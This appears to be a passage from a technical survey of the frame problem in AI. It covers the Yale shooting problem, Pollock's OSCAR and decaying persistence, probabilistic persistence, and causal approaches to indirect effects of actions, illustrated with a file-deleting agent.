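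Let S1 be the situation after loading, S2 the situation after waiting, and S3 the situation after the shot. Before abnormalities are minimized, the axioms imply only that Fred is alive in S0 and that the gun is loaded in S1. Everything else depends on which abnormalities occur.

There must be at least one, as the state of the gun in S2 shows. If the gun is loaded in S2, then by axiom 3 the shot is abnormal with respect to Fred's being alive. If the gun is not loaded in S2, then it stopped being loaded during the wait, since axiom 2 makes it loaded in S1. By axiom 4, that can happen only if waiting was abnormal with respect to the gun's being loaded. Every model therefore contains ab(alive, shoot, S2) or ab(loaded, wait, S1), and a model that contains just one of them is minimal. There are two such models, counting only abnormalities in the three actions that take place:

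| | Fred dies | The gun unloads itself |
|---|---|---|
| S0, at the start | alive | alive |
| S1, after loading | alive, loaded | alive, loaded |
| S2, after waiting | alive, loaded | alive, not loaded |
| S3, after the shot | dead, loaded | alive |
| Only abnormality | ab(alive, shoot, S2) | ab(loaded, wait, S1) |

(The gun is still loaded after killing Fred because no axiom states that firing empties it.)

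Readers of the story expect Fred to die. But circumscription compares lists of abnormalities only by whether one contains the other, and here neither does. Counting the abnormalities would not help, since each model has one. The only conclusions left are those true in both models: Fred is alive and the gun is loaded in S1, Fred is alive in S2, and Fred is either alive or dead in S3.

A loaded gun is still loaded after waiting, and adding this fact as an axiom would remove the unwanted model. But it would be a frame axiom, and the default was supposed to make frame axioms unnecessary.

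To explain how the unwanted model arises, Hanks and McDermott build both models one assumption at a time. Working forward from S0, they assume that Fred survives the loading, then that he stays alive and the gun stays loaded during the wait. The shot must then be abnormal. Working backward from S3, they first assume that the shot is normal, so Fred survives it. The gun therefore was not loaded in S2, so something abnormal happened to it during the wait. Each assumption applies the same default, and nothing in the axioms makes one direction preferable to the other.

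This surprised people because the familiar conflicts involved two opposed defaults. In the standard example, Quakers are normally pacifists, Republicans are normally not, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. It is sensible for a logic to leave open whether Nixon was a pacifist. In the shooting problem, a single default conflicts with itself, and leaving open whether Fred dies is plainly wrong.

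### Whether another logic would help

Hanks and McDermott claimed that the failure did not depend on which logic was used. They kept the axioms and replaced circumscription with a default rule of Reiter's kind, which assumes any instance of ¬ab that is consistent with the rest. In Reiter's logic, an extension is a set of beliefs reached by applying the defaults until no more can be applied. The shooting axioms have two extensions, one for each model in the table. McDermott's own nonmonotonic logic gives the same two outcomes. Replacing the situation calculus with a different notation for time made no difference either.

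Rewording the story does not remove the problem and can add to it. In their 1989 paper *Temporal Projection and Explanation*, Baker and Ginsberg start with the gun already loaded and leave out the explicit statement that shooting is abnormal. They get the same two outcomes plus a third, in which Fred drops dead during the wait.

Reiter's view, as Hanks and McDermott report it, offers a possible defense. A reasoner with several extensions picks one and reasons within it until new information forces a change, so having two extensions is not a defect. Hanks and McDermott replied that the logic provides no way to single out an extension, so the choice, which is the part that matters here, has to come from outside the logic. Their reply seems right for an agent that must act, because knowing that Fred is dead in one acceptable set of beliefs and alive in another doesn't help it decide whether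 to call an ambulance.

### Putting changes off as long as possible

Only the forward way of building a model gives the right answer. Yoav Shoham, also at Yale, called the models it produces chronologically minimal, meaning that abnormalities come as late as possible. The gun's unloading would be an abnormality in S1, while Fred's death is one in S2, so a reasoner who postpones abnormalities concludes that the gun stays loaded and Fred dies. Shoham's own logic minimizes what is *known* about each situation, from the earliest onward. A workshop discussion of Bell's *Chronological Minimization and Explanation* distinguishes this from minimizing change in chronological order, which several other researchers proposed around the same time.

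Kautz formalized one version in *The Logic of Persistence*. Time runs in steps, and a fact is "clipped" when it stops being true. One model is at least as good as another if every clipping in it either also occurs in the other model or comes after some clipping that only the other model contains. In Kautz's account of the shooting, John is alive and the gun is loaded at time 1, and someone fires it at time 3, which also empties it. If John dies, both facts are clipped at time 4. If the gun unloads itself, the fact that it is loaded is clipped at time 2 or 3. The model where John dies is better because all its clippings come after that one.

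Hanks had written a program that did the same thing without a special logic, by working forward in time to determine which facts persist. He and McDermott took this as a reason to doubt the logical approach. They argued that if a separate theory is needed to decide which models are right, restating that theory as a circumscription axiom adds little. Kautz thought this pessimism was premature, because an ordering on models can explain why the program gives correct answers when it does.

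At the end of the paper, Kautz gives an example where the method goes wrong. Someone parks a car in the morning and learns at time 1000 that it is gone. Because the method puts off changes as long as possible, it implies that the car was in the parking lot until just before the discovery, but a thief could just as well have taken it five minutes after its owner left. Kautz concludes that the method often works only because causes come before their effects, and that a proper treatment of persistence would need "a richer theory of causation".

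The same mistake would cause problems for the agent that deletes "test" at step 40 and first looks inside "data" at step 60. Using chronological minimization, the agent would conclude that the files were there until step 59. It would then suspect the program that had just crashed, and would keep trusting everything it had computed from "data" since step 40.

The method also fails when the order of events is known but the starting conditions are not. Baker and Ginsberg describe a "murder mystery", adapted from Kautz, in which Fred is alive at the start, someone shoots and then waits, and Fred is dead at the end. The story doesn't say whether the gun was loaded, but the natural conclusion is that it was. Putting off changes favors the model in which the shot does nothing and Fred dies for no reason during the wait. Preferring early changes would have him die at the shot, but it still would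 not follow that the gun was loaded.

Hanks and McDermott also noted that if several years had passed between the wait and the shot, it would be reasonable to assume that the gun was no longer loaded. The rules above do not make persistence less certain over time. The philosopher John Pollock addressed this gap in the 1990s.

### Repairs by Lifschitz and Baker

Lifschitz (1987), in *Formal Theories of Action (Preliminary Report)*, stated the causal connections between actions and changes as axioms. One axiom is that shooting a loaded gun causes Fred to stop being alive. In this approach, nothing changes without a cause. Lifschitz then minimized the list of causal connections instead of the list of abnormalities.

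The model where Fred dies has only the connections in the axioms, which are that loading makes the gun loaded and shooting it kills. The model where the gun unloads itself must include those connections too, because the axioms hold in every model, and it needs an extra one by which waiting unloads guns. Its connections now properly include those of the first model, so it is no longer minimal, and Fred dies. Minimizing connections also solves the murder mystery, since a loaded gun explains the death without any new connection.

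Baker and Ginsberg objected that nobody can write down every causal connection, because some changes follow from others. Suppose one adds the fluent "dead" and a law that Fred is dead exactly when he is not alive. Shooting should then cause him to be dead, but no axiom states this directly. Minimizing the causal connections allows an absurd alternative in which loading the gun kills Fred and the shot causes nothing.

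Andrew Baker kept the persistence axiom and looked for the fault in the minimization. His first solution let the function do(a, s) vary, so that minimizing could change which situation an action leads to. He and Ginsberg then developed the related idea that whether an action is abnormal should depend on the state of the world, not on the history that produced it. In the unloading model, nobody fires a loaded gun at a living Fred, so the model avoids the abnormality that such a shot would cause. Baker and Ginsberg therefore added an axiom that every consistent combination of fluent values describes some situation. Every model then includes a situation in which Fred is alive and the gun is loaded, and shooting in that state is abnormal. Unloading the gun during the wait now adds a second abnormality instead of avoiding the first, so this approach also rules out the unloading model.

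Baker and Ginsberg's solution handles the murder mystery without a list of causes, but it requires fluents that describe each state completely. They admitted that this condition was fairly restrictive. It is reasonable for a gun and one victim, but much less so for an agent that has seen only part of a disk. Reiter's successor state axioms avoid the puzzle by listing everything that can unload a gun, which does not include waiting.

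Assuming that change is rare does not determine which change happened. When the agent finds "data" empty at step 60, its own deletion may have emptied the folder, or a colleague with access to the same disk may have cleared it at step 55. Each explanation requires one exception to persistence. To choose between them, the agent has to find out whether "test" contained a link, or ask the colleague.

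## Pollock's account of how persistence is presumed and defeated, 1996 to 1998

In *Perceiving and Reasoning about a Changing World* (1998), Pollock, a longtime epistemologist at the University of Arizona, proposed two changes to the default rules of the 1980s. The presumption that a fact persists should weaken with time, and a known cause of change should cancel that presumption. He had published an early version of his rules in 1996, and he tested them by running them in OSCAR, his program for defeasible reasoning.

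### Rebutting and undercutting defeaters

A defeasible reason supports a conclusion without guaranteeing it, and a defeater is whatever cancels that support. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite conclusion, while an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the original reason supports the conclusion in the current situation.

In *Defeasible Reasoning*, a later and plainer account, Pollock explains the difference with an example about swans. Someone has seen many swans, all white, and concludes that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, says that some are not, which rebuts the conclusion. Then Simon, who is reliable, says that Herbert is incompetent. Simon's claim breaks the link between Herbert's saying something and its being true, but it is no evidence about the color of swans, since an incompetent ornithologist can be right by accident. The original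 conclusion therefore stands again.

Both kinds of defeater can arise for the folder "data". Suppose the agent lists the folder's contents at step 10 and sees the file f. If it lists them again at step 60 and finds the folder empty, it has a rebutting defeater for the belief that f is still there. If it learns instead that the first listing came from an outdated cache, it has an undercutting defeater, which removes its reason to think that f is in the folder without giving it a reason to think that f isn't.

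When two equally strong reasons support opposite conclusions, both conclusions are defeated, which Pollock calls collective defeat. If one reason is stronger, it defeats the other. For example, if two equally reliable people come into a windowless room and one says it is raining while the other says it is not, a sensible listener forms no belief about whether it is raining.

### How a belief weakens with age

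In Pollock's system, if something appears to be so at time t, that is a defeasible reason to believe that it was so at t. Because each belief includes a time, there is no conflict when an object looks red at one time and blue later. The object may have changed, so both beliefs can be true.

An agent also needs beliefs about things it isn't currently observing. A robot that compares two meters but can read only one at a time has to presume, while reading the second, that the first hasn't changed. Pollock calls this step temporal projection, and he argued that nobody could learn it from experience alone. To find out that objects tend to keep their colors, an observer has to examine an object twice and recognize it as the same one. But people recognize objects largely by their visible properties. If a desk and a chair could swap shapes, colors and places while nobody watched, an observer would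 take each for the other and record no change. So an agent must start with a general presumption of stability, which experience can then refine. The argument does not determine how strong that initial presumption should be.

The strength comes from a short calculation. Let ρ be the probability that a fact true at one moment is still true at the next. Pollock assumes that a false fact stays false with the same probability. If p is the probability that the fact is true now, then one step later it is

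ρp + (1 − ρ)(1 − p) = (2ρ − 1)p + (1 − ρ)

The first term on the left covers a fact that was true and stayed true, and the second covers one that was false and became true. Starting from certainty and repeating the step Δt times gives

½(2ρ − 1)^Δt + ½

As time passes, this falls toward ½, which is no better than a coin toss. OSCAR measures the strength of a reason on a scale where a probability of ½ counts as 0 and certainty counts as 1, so a probability p has strength 2(p − ½). The rule for temporal projection is therefore that believing P at t is a defeasible reason, of strength (2ρ − 1)^Δt, to believe P at t + Δt. Pollock set ρ to 0.999, so the strength is 0.998^Δt:

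| Steps since the fact was last seen | Strength | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.961 | 0.980 |
| 50 | 0.905 | 0.952 |
| 350 | 0.496 | 0.748 |
| 1,000 | 0.135 | 0.568 |

In the main example, an object called Fred looks red at cycle 1 of OSCAR's run and blue at cycle 30, and OSCAR has to determine its color at cycle 50. Without decay, the early sighting is as good a reason for "red at 50" as the later one is for "blue at 50", so the two defeat each other and OSCAR reaches no answer. With decay, OSCAR gives red a support of 0.904 and blue 0.960, so it concludes that Fred is blue. (The figure for red fits 50 elapsed steps, but cycles 1 and 50 are 49 apart, which would give 0.907 and the same answer.) OSCAR had answered "red" before cycle 30 and withdrew that answer when the new sighting came in.

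The question about Fred required support of at least 0.5. A single sighting provides that much for about 350 steps, but very little support remains after 1,000. Pollock chose ρ and the time scale arbitrarily, so these numbers have no empirical basis. The assumption of symmetry is also doubtful for many facts. For example, a deleted file is less likely to reappear than an existing file is to disappear. If a fact that stopped being true never became true again, its probability after 1,000 steps would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37, instead of 0.57.

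If an agent has learned that a particular fact lasts from one moment to the next with some probability other than the built-in value ρ, this knowledge undercuts the projection, and the agent reasons from the learned probability instead.

### Inference on demand

One observation supports infinitely many conclusions, one for each later time. OSCAR therefore projects a fact forward only when something raises the question of whether it holds at a given time. It then searches its stored beliefs for an earlier time at which the fact held.

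OSCAR receives some questions from outside and generates others itself. Each time it draws a defeasible conclusion, it adds the possible defeaters to its list of open questions. In another run from Pollock's paper, Fred looks red at cycle 1. At cycle 20 a reliable informant named Merrill reports that the observer is wearing blue-tinted glasses, and at cycle 30 Fred looks blue. OSCAR first changes its answer from red to blue. This leads it to check whether the glasses were still on at cycle 30, and it concludes by projection from cycle 20 that they were. That conclusion undercuts the evidence for blue, so OSCAR changes its answer back to red.

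Projecting a belief afresh each time it is needed would also be slow, and other beliefs would go out of date in the meantime. People avoid this by thinking "the wall is red" without attaching a date. Pollock gave OSCAR undated beliefs too. The program treats each one as a belief about the present until something defeats it, and lowers its strength as time passes.

### Why projection excludes disjunctions

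Projecting some statements leads to absurd results. Suppose the agent sees at step 10 that f is in "data". It follows logically that either f is in "data" or the backup is complete. If the agent may project this "or" statement to step 60, and then sees that f is gone, it can conclude that the backup is complete, even though it has no evidence about the backup. The agent's only reason to believe the "or" statement was that f was in "data", so it should no longer believe the statement once f is gone.

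Pollock therefore allows projection only for statements he calls temporally projectible, and disjunctions are not projectible. He also excludes many negations, because they amount to disjunctions. "Fred is not red", for example, amounts to "Fred is blue or green or yellow or some other color". "Jones is not alive" is projectible, however, because it means the same as "Jones is dead".

Pollock admitted that he had no theory of which statements qualify. As a stopgap, OSCAR accepts simple statements, the negations of those on a special list, and combinations of these joined by "and". In the later *Defeasible Reasoning*, Pollock still calls the problem unsolved. He also argued that every theory of persistence faces it and that other authors had overlooked it. This criticism is partly fair. Reiter's default excludes the example, but only because it applies just to the fluents that someone has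 chosen to name, which is the same stopgap that OSCAR uses.

### The causal undercutting defeater

Projection alone does not solve the Yale shooting problem, since "loaded" and "alive" should both persist. Applying the persistence default in order of time gives the right result for the shooting but fails on Kautz's stolen car. In Pollock's sharper version of that example, the thief is known to have come at either t1 or t2. Working forward in time then puts the theft at t2, although there is no reason in the story to prefer the later time.

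Pollock's diagnosis was that the shooting involves a causal law and the theft does not. People think of a causal process as unfolding in time, with each change forced by what has already happened. To know that a shot kills is, in part, to stop presuming that the victim will survive it. He therefore left the order of reasoning alone and added a defeater. His first version, principle (4), comes to this, where F is the fact that one would like to project, A an action and C the condition under which the action has its effect:

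If A and C are both true at t + ε, and together they cause ¬F, this undercuts the inference from F at t to F at t + ε + δ.

Here ε is the time until the action, and δ is any further time after it.

The word "cause" makes trouble. Suppose two attackers shoot the same person at the same moment, and either shot would have been fatal. Philosophers commonly hold that a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened. By that standard neither shot caused the death, and principle (4) would leave the victim presumed alive. Pollock replaced causes with causal sufficiency. "A when C is causally sufficient for ¬F after an interval ε" means that, by a law of nature, whenever A happens while C is true, F is false for at least some period that begins once ε has passed. The final rule is:

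Suppose that A and C are true at t1, and that A when C is causally sufficient for ¬F after an interval ε. This undercuts the inference from F at an earlier time t0 to F at any time t later than t1 + ε.

In the paper's version of the shooting, the gun is loaded and Jones is alive at time 20. Someone fires the gun at time 30, and firing it while it is loaded is sufficient for death after an interval of 10. The program projects "loaded" from 20 to 30, and this conclusion stands because the program has no law by which anything in between unloads the gun. The gun is therefore loaded when it is fired, which defeats the projection of "alive" past time 40. The unwanted argument, which infers from Jones's survival that the gun was unloaded, then fails because it depends on that defeated projection.

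An undercutting defeater only removes the presumption that Jones is alive. A second rule, causal implication, supplies the reason to believe that Jones is dead. It combines the law with projection, because the law by itself implies only that Jones is dead for some period after time 40.

Pollock then added a resuscitation at time 45, which takes 5 units to work, and asked whether Jones is alive at time 60. OSCAR first answered yes by simple projection from time 20, withdrew that answer after factoring in the shot, and answered yes again because of the resuscitation. To get this right, Pollock had to make conclusions drawn by causal implication open to causal undercutting too. An agent that deletes a folder at step 40 and restores it from a backup at step 50 needs the same pair of rules.

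In the stolen car example, the causal defeater gives no reason to prefer either time for the disappearance, because the owner knows of no event sufficient for it. Pollock wanted to leave the timing open, but his other rules may not. Parking the car is a reason to presume that it was still there just after t1, but finding the space empty at t3 is not a matching reason to believe that the car was already gone at that earlier time, because projection runs only forward. The paper does not include a run of this example.

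If the agent finds "data" empty at step 60, the rule can help it tell whether it or a colleague deleted the contents, but only if the agent knows of a cause. If it knows that "test" linked to "data" and that its command followed links, it has reason to believe that the folder has been empty since step 40. Otherwise it has only the observation that the folder is empty. That observation defeats the old belief without causing the contradiction that it would cause under Reiter's successor state axioms.

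### Qualifications, indirect effects and what OSCAR ran

Nobody can list all the conditions under which a struck match will light. Pollock therefore required the agent to believe only that there are further conditions it cannot state, that these conditions are met, and that together with the known ones they are sufficient for the effect. People learn this by finding that dry matches usually light when struck. Both causal rules work with this weaker knowledge, and if the match fails to light, the observation defeats the prediction. This explains well how someone can act without a complete list, but it does not help anyone foresee the unusual case in which an unlisted condition fails.

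Pollock's answer on indirect effects was bolder. He concluded that the problem they pose "simply does not arise in this framework". Striking a match displaces air, warms the atmosphere very slightly and makes that match unavailable for future use. An axiom that lists every such effect would be too long to use, but any effect left out might one day matter. OSCAR derives an effect only when a question about it comes up, so the program can store many causal laws without working through their consequences after every action.

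That is true of how much computation reasoning takes, but it doesn't explain what prompts the agent to ask the right question. A planner usually knows which facts its plan depends on and can ask about those. A side effect is by definition not part of the task, so the task gives the agent little reason to ask about it.

Pollock's hardest test has the same limitation. Shoham had doubted that systems of this kind could predict the more distant future, using colliding billiard balls as his example. In Pollock's test, one ball starts at (0, 3) with velocity (0.5, 0) and the other at (1, 0) with velocity (0.4, 0.3). They meet at (5, 3) at time 10 and exchange velocities, which puts the first ball at (9, 6) at time 20. OSCAR derived both results. It needed an extra law that a moving ball does not stay where it is, because projection would otherwise have kept each ball at its starting point. But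 the input included the question of whether the two balls collide at time 10. Pollock wrote that noticing an impending collision is "not a trivial task", and that OSCAR solves the problem if someone points out the possible collisions. With 100 balls on a table, most of the work would be finding which pairs to ask about.

The program was fast on small examples, solving the shooting problem in 0.05 seconds and the billiard problem in under a second on a Macintosh of the time. Pollock described OSCAR as, to his knowledge, the first implemented, fully general solution to the frame problem. In *OSCAR*, a later description of the program, he remarked that the undercutting defeaters are often the hardest part of such an analysis to get right.

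### A separate rate for each kind of fact

A single ρ for every fact is crude, since a parked truck is less likely to stay where it is than a glacier. Other researchers had already tried separate rates. Dean and Kanazawa's *Probabilistic Temporal Reasoning* (1988) starts from the problem that ordinary defaults may force an agent to believe a fact lasts forever because it cannot infer with certainty that anything ended it. Their *Persistence and Probabilistic Projection* (1989) gives the example of a commuter who leaves a newspaper on a train. The newspaper will probably be gone by the next trip, but the commuter cannot predict who will take it or when.

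Dean and Kanazawa gave each fluent at least one persistence rule of its own, usually of the form e^(−λt), where λ is the rate of decay and t is the time since the fact became true. Their main example is a robot foreman that decides which trucks to load at a factory. If the probability that a waiting truck is still at the dock falls by 5 percent every 15 minutes, it is 0.95⁴, or about 0.81, after an hour and 0.95¹⁶, or about 0.44, after four hours. Over longer periods the probability approaches 0 rather than ½, because the rule does not allow for trucks that come back.

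The robot may not know exactly when a truck arrived. If f(z) is the probability density for an arrival at time z, then the probability that the truck is there at time t is

∫ f(z) e^(−λ(t − z)) dz, taken over all z up to t

The calculation weights each possible arrival time by its probability and by the chance that the truck has stayed since then. A known event, such as the factory's closing, can further reduce the probability that the truck is still there. Dean and Kanazawa noted that this reduction tends to count some departures twice, because the decay rate already includes them. Their program updates every stored fact at each time step, whereas OSCAR reasons about persistence only when given a question.

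The robot estimates the decay rates by recording how long trucks wait before they leave unloaded and taking the average as the half-life. This is rough, since in true exponential decay the half-life is only about 69% of the average. Dean and Kanazawa were more concerned about the shape of the curve. Exponential decay is steepest at the start, while real drivers wait for some time before they begin to leave. With the wrong curve, the planner may load the later of two trucks first. Dean and Kanazawa therefore added an initial period without decay, and described straight-line decay as an alternative. *A Model for Reasoning About Persistence and Causation* (Dean and Kanazawa, 1989) later expressed knowledge about causes and persistence as a network of probabilities.

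Tenenberg (1990), in *Abandoning the Completeness Assumptions*, explained why such statistics are useful when other people are active in the same place. In Tenenberg's example, a mug in a lounge is still there a moment later between 90% and 95% of the time. That figure accounts for everyone who might take the mug, so the agent doesn't need to know who they are. If the agent leaves the lounge holding the mug, a more specific statistic applies, and the chance that the mug is still in the lounge is at most 2%. The figures depend heavily on circumstances; for example, a $100 bill stays in place much longer in a bank vault than on a sidewalk.

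The drawback of specific statistics is that the number of possible circumstances grows very quickly. Pollock pointed out that a complete set of probabilities for just 300 true-or-false statements has about 2³⁰⁰, or 10⁹⁰, entries. Dean and Kanazawa avoided this by assuming that the conditions in their rules are independent of one another. That assumption is often false on a disk, where one command can remove many files at once.

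### When a side effect leaves the old belief standing

The folder example shows how much the agent has to know already. Suppose that it saw f in "data" at step 10, deleted "test" at step 40, and at step 60 has to decide whether f is still there. Pollock's rules give these results:

| What the agent knows at step 60 | Conclusion about f |
|---|---|
| "test" linked to "data", and the command follows links | gone since step 40 |
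| The command follows links, but nothing about a link in "test" | still there, strength 0.905 |
| "test" linked to "data", but not how the command treats links | still there, strength 0.905 |
| Neither fact, but a new listing shows an empty folder | gone, time unknown |
| Neither fact, and no new listing | still there, strength 0.905 |

In the second case, the rules at least lead OSCAR to a useful question. Once it has a causal law and a record of the action, it tries to establish whether the law's condition held, which here means whether "test" contained a link. By step 60 the agent can no longer check, because the deletion removed the link along with the folder. It could have checked if it had tried to work out before step 40 whether f would survive the command. OSCAR does not search in the same way for laws it lacks, so in the third case it does not try to find out how the command works.

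Even an agent in the first case may go wrong for a while. Pollock called a conclusion justified if it survives all the arguments the agent has constructed so far, and warranted if it would survive every argument the agent could construct from what it knows. An agent that knows about the link and the command, but has not yet combined the two, is justified in believing that f is safe, though the belief is not warranted. A program that reasons in a language as rich as ordinary logic cannot always wait for warrant, because the search for defeaters may never end. It has to act on the conclusions it has reached so far and be ready to revise them.

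Decay is the only part of the account that weakens a belief when the agent has neither foreseen a change nor seen one. An agent could use it to decide when to check a belief again. Dean and Kanazawa proposed something similar for plans, where the planner reconsiders when expected value falls below a threshold. If an agent with an explicit store of dated beliefs rechecked every fact whose strength had fallen below 0.9, it would look at "data" again at step 63, in time to restore the files before the backup at step 90 overwrites the last good copy. With the threshold of 0.5 from the question about Fred, it would not look until step 357.

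If the agent learned a separate rate for each kind of fact, this reminder would come later. Files of measurements rarely disappear, so an agent that had learned their rate accurately would trust an old listing for a long time. If such a file vanishes once in 100,000 steps on average, the probability that f is still there at step 90 is more than 0.999.

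## Indirect effects of actions, 1987 to 2015

Flipping a switch directly changes only the switch's position. In an example from *Ramification and Causality* (Thielscher, 1997), it also turns off a light. Someone in the dark room then runs into a chair, the chair falls into a television set, and the set implodes and activates the fire alarm.

Unintended consequences often occur when an agent intends the direct effect of an action, but some fact or law it did not have in mind leads to further changes. Nobody would include a fire alarm going off in a description of flipping a switch, so a program has to derive such effects from general knowledge of how facts depend on one another. It also has to limit its assumption that facts persist, because a fact can change even if no description of the action mentions it.

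### State constraints

Ginsberg and Smith introduced an early general method in *Reasoning about action. I* (1988), first published in 1987. They meant it for rich domains, where nobody can anticipate every situation. The method uses state constraints, which are statements that hold in every possible state of the world. One example is that a room is stuffy if and only if both its air ducts are blocked. To find the result of an action, a program adds the direct effect to its list of facts, keeps all the constraints, and removes only as many old facts as it must to avoid a contradiction.

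In Ginsberg and Smith's example, a robot moves a television from a bookcase to a table with a picture hanging above it. One constraint is that anything on the table obscures the picture. The program therefore drops the fact that the picture is visible, although nobody wrote a rule about televisions and pictures.

The method can leave more than one outcome. Suppose a plant stands on one duct and the robot puts the television on the other. Either the room becomes stuffy, or the air pressure pushes the plant off its duct. Ginsberg and Smith keep only what is true in both outcomes, so the program's model no longer specifies whether the room is stuffy or where the plant is. This is sensible if the plant's weight is unknown.

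In *Reasoning About Action Using a Possible Models Approach*, Winslett objected that the result depends on which facts someone happened to write down. For the same room, there are two possible outcomes if the list includes the fact that the room is not stuffy, but only one, a stuffy room, if that fact merely follows from others on the list.

The method can also produce false beliefs. In another of Winslett's examples, Aunt Agatha asks a robot to put the television on either duct, then on duct 1, and later to take it off duct 1. The program still has the old statement that the television is on duct 1 or duct 2, so it infers that the television is on duct 2, when it could be anywhere except duct 1. An agent that keeps written notes about a system could make the same mistake with an outdated "either-or" note.

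Winslett compared complete states instead of lists of sentences. A new state is possible if it satisfies the direct effect and the constraints, and no other such state makes only some of the same changes to the old one. The result no longer depends on how the sentences are worded, but the method still allows strange outcomes. For example, when the television is moved off one duct, a birdcage on the other duct may move to the first by itself.

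### The suitcase

Lin (1995), in *Embracing Causality in Specifying the Indirect Effects of Actions*, argued that constraints on which facts can be true together are too weak to determine what an action causes. Lin's example is a suitcase with two latches, L1 and L2, that springs open when both are up:

up(L1) ∧ up(L2) → open

Suppose that L1 is down, L2 is up and the suitcase is closed. Someone lifts L1. Minimal change allows two outcomes:

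| Fact | Before | The suitcase opens | The other latch falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 is up | no | yes | yes |
| L2 is up | yes | yes | no |
| The suitcase is open | no | yes | no |

Both outcomes satisfy the constraint. Each changes L1 and one other fact, and neither set of changes contains the other.

The absurd outcome arises because the constraint is logically equivalent to this one:

up(L1) ∧ ¬open → ¬up(L2)

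This is correct as a rule for interpreting evidence, since anyone who sees that L1 is up and the suitcase is closed can conclude that L2 is down. But the closed lid doesn't push L2 down. Thielscher makes the same point about a light controlled by two switches, and concludes that such formulas contain evidential but no causal information.

One possible repair is to rank the facts, so that the lid changes more readily than the latches. Winslett had suggested such priorities for the room with the ducts. Thielscher's counterexample is a circuit in which closing a third switch activates a relay, which pulls the second switch open. The switches need a high rank so that they don't change whenever a light should come on. But with that ranking, the program also allows the first switch to change and the second to stay where it is. More ranks would solve this case, but whoever assigns them would have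 to work out in advance the chain of effects that the program was supposed to find.

### Causal laws

Lin's own remedy was a new predicate, Caused(p, v, s), meaning that something causes fact p to have the value v in situation s. The law for the suitcase becomes:

up(L1, s) ∧ up(L2, s) → Caused(open, true, s)

A fact keeps its old value unless something causes it to change. No causal law makes a latch fall, so latch L2 stays up and the suitcase opens.

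McCain and Turner, in *A Causal Theory of Ramifications and Qualifications*, expressed the idea as a test that any proposed next state must pass. They write a causal law as φ ⇒ ψ, which allows a program to infer ψ from φ but not to reason backward from ¬ψ to ¬φ. Let S be the old state, E the direct effect of the action, and C the set of causal laws. Then T is a possible next state if

T = {L : (S ∩ T) ∪ E ⊢_C L}

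L stands for any single fact or its negation, and ⊢_C means "one can derive, using logic and the causal laws in C". S ∩ T contains the facts that are the same in both states, and persistence explains these. Everything else in T must follow from the direct effect, the persisting facts and the causal laws.

The suitcase needs one law, up(L1) ∧ up(L2) ⇒ open. The direct effect is up(L1), and the test gives these results:

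| Proposed next state | Persisting facts and direct effect | What follows | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 up, L2 up, open | up(L1), up(L2) | open | yes |
| L1 up, L2 down, closed | up(L1), ¬open | nothing about L2 | no |
| L1 up, L2 up, closed | up(L1), up(L2), ¬open | open, a contradiction | no |

The second state fails because nothing explains why L2 fell.

The link in the folder "test" can be treated the same way. Let *link* mean that "test" contains a link to "data", *stored* that the file f is in "data", and *shown* that f appears under "test". The constraint is that *shown* is true exactly when *link* and *stored* are both true. All three are true when the agent's command starts clearing out "test", and the command's direct effect is ¬*shown*.

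Minimal change again allows two outcomes. Either f is gone from "data", or the link is gone and f is safe. Both are realistic, unlike the outcome in which a latch falls. By Ginsberg and Smith's cautious rule, the program would stop believing that f is safe, which is the right response for an agent that doesn't know how its command treats links.

For a command that follows links, the causal law is:

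link ∧ ¬shown ⇒ ¬stored

Only the loss of f now passes the test. The link still exists at this stage, and the link and the direct effect together imply ¬stored. The command later removes the link and the folder, but nothing restores f. Because the law is written for every pair of folders, it also covers a link inside "data" to a third folder, which required another operator in STRIPS.

A constraint also doesn't determine whether an action that would violate it has further effects or is impossible. McCain and Turner imagine an emperor who has decreed that at most one of two blocks may be yellow. The second block is yellow, and someone tries to paint the first one yellow. If the decree is written as True ⇒ ¬(Y1 ∧ Y2), the second block changes color. If it is written as (Y1 ∧ Y2) ⇒ False, the action is impossible.

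The same choice arises in databases. Suppose every order must belong to an existing customer, and an agent deletes a customer who has 12 orders. Depending on its settings, the database may reject the deletion or delete the orders too. The agent can't tell which will happen from the rule alone.

### Chains, brief changes and standing causes

Many researchers thought that STRIPS could not handle indirect effects because it leaves every unlisted fact unchanged. In *Computing Ramifications by Postprocessing*, Thielscher replied that a program could treat the STRIPS result as a first approximation and correct it. The program applies one causal relationship at a time, such as "lifting L1 causes the suitcase to open if L2 is up", until the state satisfies all the constraints. It also records which effects have occurred, because the same intermediate state may need different corrections depending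 on which effects led to it.

Thielscher's procedure generates causal relationships from the constraints and a list of which kinds of fact can directly influence which others, so they don't all have to be written by hand. For the suitcase, only the influence of each latch on the lid has to be listed. Causal relationships can also replace a much larger number of action laws. If one main switch belongs to 10 circuits, each with its own second switch and light, describing every combination separately would take 2¹¹ = 2,048 action laws, compared with 4 × 10 = 40 causal relationships.

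Working step by step can also reveal effects that minimal change would rule out. In another of Thielscher's circuits, closing a switch may turn on a light for an instant before a relay cuts it off. A detector that registers any light may then stay activated. Minimal change rejects this outcome because there are strictly fewer changes if the detector stays off. Similarly, an agent might make a folder public for a second before a security rule makes it private again, but by then the system could have emailed an invitation to everyone in the company.

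Researchers disagreed about what the cause is in such laws. In Lin's law, the suitcase opens because the latches are up. Grünwald objected that it opens because someone puts them up, not merely because they are up. In the Electronic Newsletter on Reasoning about Actions and Change (1998), Lifschitz defended Lin with the philosopher John Searle's example of gravity, which explains why a table presses on a rug but isn't an event. Erik Sandewall asked why the two kinds of causation should share one notation.

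The distinction matters when an agent tries to undo something. Under Lin's law, nobody can keep the lid closed while both latches are up, whereas a law about the act of lifting the latches would allow it. Similarly, an agent that restores lost files needs to know whether a single command deleted them or a cleanup rule is still running and will delete them again.

### The event calculus

Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced the event calculus in 1986, and Murray Shanahan later developed it further. Instead of building each situation from the previous one with do(a, s), it places events on a single timeline. The formula happens(e, t) records that event e occurs at time t, whoever or whatever brings it about. An event *initiates* a fluent if it makes the fluent true, and *terminates* it if it makes it false. A fluent is *clipped* between two times if some event terminates it in between:

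clipped(t1, f, t2) ↔ ∃e, t (happens(e, t) ∧ t1 < t < t2 ∧ terminates(e, f, t))

The main rule for persistence is:

happens(e, t1) ∧ initiates(e, f, t1) ∧ t1 < t2 ∧ ¬clipped(t1, f, t2) → holds(f, t2)

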